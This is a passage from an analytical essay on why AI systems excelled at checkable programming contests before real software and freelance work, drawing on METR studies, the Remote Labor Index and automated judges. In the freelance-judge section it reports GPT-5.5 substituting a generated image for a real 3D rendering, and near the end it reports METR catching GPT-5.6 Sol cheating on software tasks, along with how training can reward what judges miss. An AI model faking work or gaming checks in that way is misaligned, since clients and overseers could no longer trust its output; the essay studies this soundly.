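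But the internet holds far more ordinary code than contest solutions, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Contest solutions have also already been marked correct by a judge, so the explanation based on training data overlaps with the one based on verification. Nvidia's Nano-CC, which learned mostly by imitation, probably also benefited from verification indirectly, through its teacher.

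#### Shorter tasks

If task length explains the gap, agents should fail at long tasks even when a program can check the result perfectly, and they do. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon fails about half of METR's twelve-hour tasks, all of which are scored automatically.

Task length alone could produce a long delay between mastering contests and mastering software. An ICPC team has five hours for all twelve problems, so few contest problems can take people longer than that. A feature that occupies a developer for a month takes about 160 hours, or five hours doubled five times. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, they would reach the month-long task 20 months after the five-hour one. At seven months per doubling, the average rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would take nearly three years.

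Large projects also require a kind of planning that contests don't. Codebases can run to millions of lines, and one of Google's has over a billion. Developers have to choose a structure that will suit features nobody has requested yet. Gu and colleagues believed in 2025 that language models could not plan at this level. The effects of length and verification are hard to separate here, because no test can show today whether a design will be easy to extend in two years.

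But length can't explain why maintainers reject patches that pass the tests, since the test result and the maintainer's decision are for the same patch. The tasks in METR's March 2026 study were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

#### No unwritten project knowledge

A contest statement contains everything a contestant needs, while developers rely on past conversations and years of experience with their code. If this unwritten knowledge explains the lag, agents should do well once developers write it down. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro gives this explanation some support, since leading systems solved most of the previously unsolved tasks after engineers added the missing requirements.

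METR's August 2025 study is evidence against the idea that agents fail at real software work because they lack private information. The two projects in the study have public discussions and good documentation, and METR read every issue and judged that none required private information. The agent still produced nothing that was ready to merge.

Some knowledge is public but never stated. A user of Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, asked for a way to load files in a certain format. Developers who add a format normally write code both to read and to save it, but Gu and colleagues report that the models wrote only the code to read it. An agent could have learned this convention from the library's other formats. In such cases, the agent has access to the knowledge but does not apply it.

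#### More computing per problem

Contest systems such as AlphaCode have used enormous computing power. If that explains their success, software agents should catch up when given similar computing power. But METR gave models so much on its software tasks that adding more no longer improved their results. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents still failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. That spending covers many tasks, so the computing power used for each one may still be well below a contest system's.

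Contests do not always require so much computing, either. Nano-CC solves about half of the ICPC 2025 problems with a single program each. The benefit of more computing also depends on verification, because writing more programs helps little without a way to find the correct one.

#### Contests measure what people find hard

Contest setters choose problems that are difficult for people, who have to remember many techniques and write correct code under time pressure. Some of this may be easy for a computer. On this view, AI could beat every contestant and still struggle with tasks that most people find easy, even when a program can check the results.

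METR's comparison of benchmarks supports this. In OSWorld and WebArena, agents do ordinary office and web tasks on a computer, and a program checks the result. In March 2025, the best agents' horizons on these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Ease of checking therefore can't be the whole explanation, because using a mouse was much harder for AI than solving contest problems, even though a program can check both. Horizons on the computer-use tasks were growing at about the same rate as on the software and reasoning tasks, but lagged by roughly two years.

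This also helps explain why AI could finish first in a contest while having a similar horizon in software. A contest ranking depends on how well people do in only a few hours. But like length, this doesn't explain why maintainers reject code that passes tests.

### What verification could contribute

If verification explains part of the lag, it could do so by speeding up learning, helping a system choose among its attempts, or only making progress easier to see.

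#### Faster learning

If automatic checks speed up learning, progress on checkable tasks should accelerate when companies do more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a large jump plausible, with time horizons on METR's tasks reaching eight hours by August 2025. The actual change was modest, and GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, so progress was roughly 50% faster than its historical rate.

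The research group Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs without external tools. A program scores that benchmark too, but Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this set-up. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, so it might have missed a change. If the difference is real, a task has to be checkable and companies have to train models on something similar for progress to accelerate.

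That makes the cause harder to identify. AI companies have deliberately worked on programming and mathematics, so extra money and attention could have produced the same acceleration. The training experiments on contest problems are more direct evidence. They show that rewards from tests improve models, though sometimes only slightly.

Learning from tests should also leave models weak at whatever the tests don't check, because they get no reward for it. Gu and colleagues make this argument about code quality, since correct but badly written code can earn the full reward. They cite evidence that models tend to repeat existing code instead of reusing a project's existing functions. METR's reviewers found many problems of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches were of better quality, so the weakness isn't permanent, though METR's study can't show what Anthropic did to reduce it.

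#### Better selection

If verification helps mainly by selecting among many attempts, AI's advantage in contests should shrink when it gets only one. It did shrink for early systems such as AlphaCode and o1-ioi, but by 2026 selection mattered much less.

Selection could still account for part of the gap in METR's studies. A system at the IOI can use the judge's scores to improve its next attempt, but METR's agents had only one attempt. A fairer comparison would let agents revise their patches after a maintainer's comments, and would measure how many rounds each patch needed before it was ready to merge. METR suggests a similar study that would compare how long agents and people take to finish a patch. If most patches became acceptable after one round, a lack of feedback would explain the gap better than a lack of ability, and the maintainer would be acting as a slow and expensive verifier.

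#### Progress that is easier to see

AI may have been improving at ordinary software work all along, and contests only made the improvement obvious by publishing rankings. This would fit the similar growth rates in METR's comparison, the weakness of the evidence that merge rates lag further each year, and OpenAI's rising success rates on internal tasks. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make skills that AI learns quickly more visible than those it learns slowly.

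But visibility can't explain why maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass the tests. Automatic scoring made AI look better at software work than it was, so anyone who judged progress by SWE-bench scores alone would have underestimated how far software work lagged behind contests.

METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that depend on judgement, which its staff score by hand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because people checked this work directly, the results show weaker ability, not just less visible progress. They don't show that a lack of automatic checking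 caused the weakness, because there are also far fewer worked examples of good AI evaluations than of good contest programs.

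## What the contrast predicts where checking is weaker

Much professional work, like METR's evaluation designs, has no automatic check. Two essays from 2025 suggest that AI will progress more slowly on such work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". In *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that a neural network can become extremely good at anything it can practise. To practise, it must be able to start afresh each time, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. Otherwise, Karpathy expects a model to improve only by imitation or through skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

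If ease of checking explains the gap between contests and software projects, AI should lag further behind on work that is even harder to check.

### The verifier's law and its critics

Wei starts by noting that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many trials to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Sometimes checking is much harder, as when someone proposes a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment but needs years to find out whether it is healthy.

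Preparation can make checking easier. A computer can mark a mathematics problem at once if it has an answer key, and a program if it has a good set of tests. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates problems that come with their own check from those that can be checked only with hidden information, such as an answer key. A model can practise on both kinds, but it will have no key when it meets a new problem, so it can check its own answer only if the problem is of the first kind, such as a sudoku.

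Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This form of the law is hard to refute, because if AI fails at such a task, a defender can reply that the task is not solvable or that AI needs more time. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved them. But Wei notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. There are therefore too few hard-to-check benchmarks to show that easy checking is why AI solved the others.

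Keles, whose earlier essay on the subject Wei recommends, gives the counterexample of factoring a large number into primes. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but practice would hardly help, because a wrong guess doesn't show how wrong it is. Keles concludes that a model needs to be able to verify progress as well as success.

Wei's conditions include graded feedback, which Wei points out can come from averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. A model learning to factor could start with three-digit numbers and improve its average, but as far as anyone knows, the tricks that work on small numbers are little use on 300-digit ones. So a model needs both a good check and easy cases that teach it something useful for harder ones.

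Karpathy has since added other conditions. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-written account of his talk that he read and posted, gives a rough formula for where models are unusually strong, which multiplies verifiability by the attention a task gets in training, the available data and the task's economic value. The formula is more realistic than verifiability alone but harder to test, since companies may give a task attention because it is easy to check.

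The amount of training data can also matter more than checking. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* attributes AI's trouble translating Tlingit, a rare language of Alaska and Canada, to the difficulty of verifying the result. A shortage of Tlingit text is the likelier cause, because models translate French well even though a program can't easily verify a French translation either.

### The parts of verifiability

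Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the real quality of the answers, and checks can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

Formal proof and freelance work are useful comparisons with contests and software projects. In formal proof, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a precise computer language, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. For freelance work, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product designs, animated videos and games, each with a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators judge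 whether a reasonable client would accept its work as a match for the professional's.

| | Contest problem | Formal proof | Software project | Freelance project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is right | The problem statement settles it | The formal statement settles it | Partial | Depends on what a client would accept |
| Time per check | Seconds | Often seconds or minutes | Minutes for tests, longer for review | Long enough to open and inspect the files |
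| Cost of another check | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Low for tests, high for review | A trained evaluator's time |
| Errors in the verdict | Few on the official judge, more on copies | Almost none | Many, of both kinds | Some, since it rests on judgement |
| Graded feedback | Subtask scores at the IOI, none at the ICPC | Accepted or rejected | Failed tests and reviewers' comments | A three-point scale with written reasons |

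A proof checker is the strictest verifier in the table, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Keles makes this objection to systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal language.

Wei thinks any layperson could quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, which is true of what a visitor sees. Timbs distinguishes checking software, which compilers and tests do well, from verifying that it is the right system for the world and will stay right. In an example from Karpathy's talk, an AI agent writing a web app matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, but people can pay with one address and log in with another. A test that used the same address for both would have passed.

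Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but nearly all the AI work failed at first, which makes agreement easy. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The index also leaves out some of the work that is hardest to check, such as search-engine optimisation, where results take time to appear.

The law could be wrong in at least three ways. AI might master weakly checked work as early as well-checked work. Experts might rate AI's work as highly as automatic checks do. And progress might not speed up when someone builds a good verifier for a task that lacked one.

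### Which tasks AI mastered first

#### Contests with a score but no known best answer

In AtCoder's heuristic division, nobody knows the best possible answer, but the judge can score every answer exactly. Wei's example of this kind of problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can compare any two arrangements by checking that the small hexagons don't overlap and measuring the large one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps improving the ones that score well, works on problems like this.

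In 2025, an OpenAI system led the heuristic final for most of its ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho). For 2026, the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. The system still won, by so much that Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

Understanding AI notes that in 2025 OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, where every problem has an exact answer. AI was therefore competitive first in the division without known right answers. This fits the part of the law about graded feedback. There, a contestant who knows the scoring rule can try a change, compute the new score and keep the change if it helped. In the algorithm division, a nearly correct program may get the same verdict as a hopeless one. Speed could also explain some of the difference, because a computer can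 try far more changes than a person in a ten-hour contest.

#### Mathematical proofs

Formal proof also fits the law. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents worked on it together. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

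Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the agents were translating known mathematics. Still, a proof checker lets 1,000 agents combine their work without a person reading every line. The theorem can be stated in one line, so people can easily confirm that the formal version matches it, but few software projects have a specification that short.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to reconcile with the law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, according to Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. Experts mark those proofs by hand. The results came a few weeks before OpenAI's gold-level result at the 2025 IOI, where a computer marks every submission. OpenAI's o3 had passed the gold threshold on the previous year's IOI problems some months earlier, so it is debatable which contest AI mastered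 first. But if ease of training were proportional to ease of checking, the gap between reaching gold in the two contests should have been much wider.

One defence of the law is that models learned from something easier to check than proofs. Many mathematics problems have numerical answers, and a model that practises on them with an answer key may learn reasoning it can also use in proofs. Proofs also meet one criterion of verifiability, because experts usually agree on whether a step is valid, even though checking is slow and expensive.

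#### Games with perfect scoring

Even perfect checking doesn't guarantee early success. A computer can tell who won a game of Go or of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but the company's AlphaStar system did not compete at the top level of StarCraft II until 2019.

In *AI for coding is still playing Go, not StarCraft*, Migdał attributes the delay to complexity and hidden information. A Go player sees the whole board, while a StarCraft player controls many units at once and can't see most of the map. Migdał compares this to running real software, where a failing service might be overloaded, affected by another company's outage or broken in a way the developers can't observe directly. The essay's view of coding agents is out of date, but the games show that complexity can delay progress by years when checking is equally good.

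#### Freelance projects

Early results on the Remote Labor Index support the law, but later ones fit it less well. In October 2025, a month after an OpenAI system solved all twelve ICPC problems, the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's freelance projects to a professional standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks scores up to July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

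The law would predict the early gap but not the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, at least if fast progress requires a fast automatic check. Part of the rise came from better tools. By July 2026, agents could operate more than 30 professional applications, work on a project for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round of testing, so the models had clearly improved too.

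Task length doesn't explain the results either. Agents do worse on METR's longer software tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that their success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals had needed increased. Agents needed only minutes for some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

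### Automatic scores and expert scores

The prediction that automatic checks will overstate AI's abilities has held up better. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches in METR's study, and the discrepancy is larger in freelance work.

To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted one threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate, about 3.3% overall, and then tried the judge on two newer models.

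| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Judge's acceptances that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | At least 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | At least 56% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, those projects would account for only 6.25 of the judge's 17.9 points, so at least 11.65 points are mistakes.

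According to the Center for AI Safety, the judge fails because proper checking requires opening files in professional software and using it well, which agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of its 3D model. The model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering the model. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file.

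The experiment shows that a judge can be well calibrated for one generation of models and wrong by a factor of two or three for the next. It doesn't show that training widened the gap, because there is no sign that either model had trained against this judge. Some loss of accuracy was also likely once the judge was applied to systems other than those used to adjust it.

### What happens after someone builds a verifier

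There is much less evidence on whether a new verifier speeds up progress. Better contest tests helped a small model learn more, but those experiments replaced a weak verifier with a stronger one. To test this convincingly, researchers could start with many similar tasks that have no automatic check, build checks for a randomly chosen half, and train the same model on each half.

Sometimes a task may become checkable only once models are good enough to make a serious attempt. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an example, in which 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that experiment, two programs argue about a handwritten digit, one defending the true label and the other a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six pixels. The post's author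 wrote a checklist of 14 requirements for a correct version.

Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The author also argues that early attempts were so poor that a check could have found little difference between them, so in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a checklist that shows progress since GPT-3.5 must distinguish some early attempts from others. The evidence also comes from a single coding task. Still, steady progress on weakly checked work could easily go unnoticed if people only ask whether the result is good enough to use.

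A checklist also lets a model learn when every attempt in a training group fails the overall task. If some attempts meet four requirements and others meet nine, their rewards differ, and training can favour the better ones.

### How weakly checked work can still improve

#### Skills that carry over

The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index may come partly from training on software. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, which developers use for programming, and agents can do a good deal of design work by writing code. For example, OpenSCAD, one of the applications they could use, builds 3D objects from a written program. An agent that has learned to find and fix its own programming errors could do the same with an OpenSCAD program.

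Robot control may be another case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The model also improved on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. But a program can presumably score these simulated tasks, so the results are better evidence that skill carries over to new tasks than that it carries over to weakly checked ones. Better vision might also explain much of the gain.

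Neither case shows the cause. Anthropic may also have trained its models directly on freelance-style projects with some other kind of reward. To measure transfer, researchers would have to train one copy of a model only on automatically checked tasks, leave another copy without that training, and have people grade both copies' work on unrelated tasks.

#### Rubrics and partial checks

A rubric breaks a vague standard into specific requirements that a person or another model can check one by one. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each freelance project but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. The evaluators therefore judged each project as a whole.

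A total score can also hide a fatal mistake. In the digit experiment, some models left out a minus sign on the lying program's turns, which made that program help its opponent. If this broke only one of the 14 requirements, the attempt would score 93% even though the experiment no longer tested what it was supposed to.

Partial checks can still be useful in training. Xu and colleagues also tried NOPO, their method of learning only from failures, outside programming with two small Qwen models. For logic puzzles, a program checked only an answer's format and certain constraints. For olympiad mathematics, the model checked its own answers for errors. The last three columns compare NOPO with GRPO, which also rewards answers that pass. They show the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

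| Model and task | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that were wrong | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, puzzles | 34.8% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, puzzles | 56.2% | 77.5% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 12.5% | 46.3% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.8% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 76.5% |

On the puzzles, about three-quarters of the accepted answers were wrong, yet NOPO raised the scores by eight to ten points. The gains in mathematics were only one to three points. Self-checking rarely rejected a correct answer, but it missed about nine out of ten errors. For the smaller model, the table's figures imply that about half of all answers were wrong, as were 46% of those that passed the check, so passing such a check is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

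#### Learned judges

A judge that gives the wrong absolute scores may still put answers in the right order, and the order matters most for training. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a judge that overscores them all by the same amount does no harm. The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

However, ranking models is easier than ranking attempts. A model's score averages the judge's verdicts on many projects, so random mistakes largely cancel out, whereas training depends on the verdict on each attempt. The judge would also favor faked work over honest work if it missed the faked bathroom picture and marked down an honest but plainer one.

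Judges can also help when no training is involved. In the July 2026 tests, a second agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it doesn't say by how much.

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and that OpenAI does not consider the grader a full replacement for experts.

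### What this means for human oversight

People are far too slow to score every training attempt on work like this. Nano-CC made about 40,000 attempts in a short round of reinforcement learning. If each had been a freelance project that took half an hour to check, one evaluator would have needed 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to check them all. A company that wants to train on such projects therefore needs a faster substitute for human evaluators, such as a rubric or a learned judge.

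Training can reward whatever the substitute misses. If a judge looks only at the pictures, a faked picture scores as well as a real one, and a model may learn that faking is easier. Systems could then improve faster at what the judge scores than at what people want. Even software tasks with automatic scoring have this problem. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

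#### Why the gap might persist

AI can produce more work at little extra cost, but people can't read any faster. Monperrus, writing about the flood of AI-written scientific papers, proposes the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and recommends automated verification. But an automated checker may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks, as the freelance judge did. Iyengar's results on short programming exercises suggest that mistakes also become harder to spot as models improve.

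Some verdicts also depend on events that nobody can speed up. Even a better judge can only predict whether a diet is healthy over decades, and its predictions need checking too.

#### Why the gap might close

People can check a sample instead of scoring everything. Rechecking roughly 400 randomly chosen verdicts is enough to estimate a judge's error rate to within about five percentage points. At half an hour each, that takes 200 hours instead of 20,000. The Center for AI Safety discovered its judge's threefold error by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's in this way. But evaluators would have to repeat the check as the model changed, and an error rate doesn't identify the wrong verdicts.

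The judge's main weakness, poor use of professional software, may also be temporary. If agents get better at using design programs, they should get better at inspecting other agents' designs. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach says Karpathy believes that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for this optimistic view, because people score the work. Its rise to 41.3% means agents got much better at work clients would accept, not just at satisfying an automated judge. The rise rules out the strongest version of the pessimistic case, in which weakly checked work hardly improves.

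But those evaluators compared each AI project with a professional's finished version. When an AI system does work that no professional has done, evaluators won't have that comparison, so checking the work will be slower and less certain.
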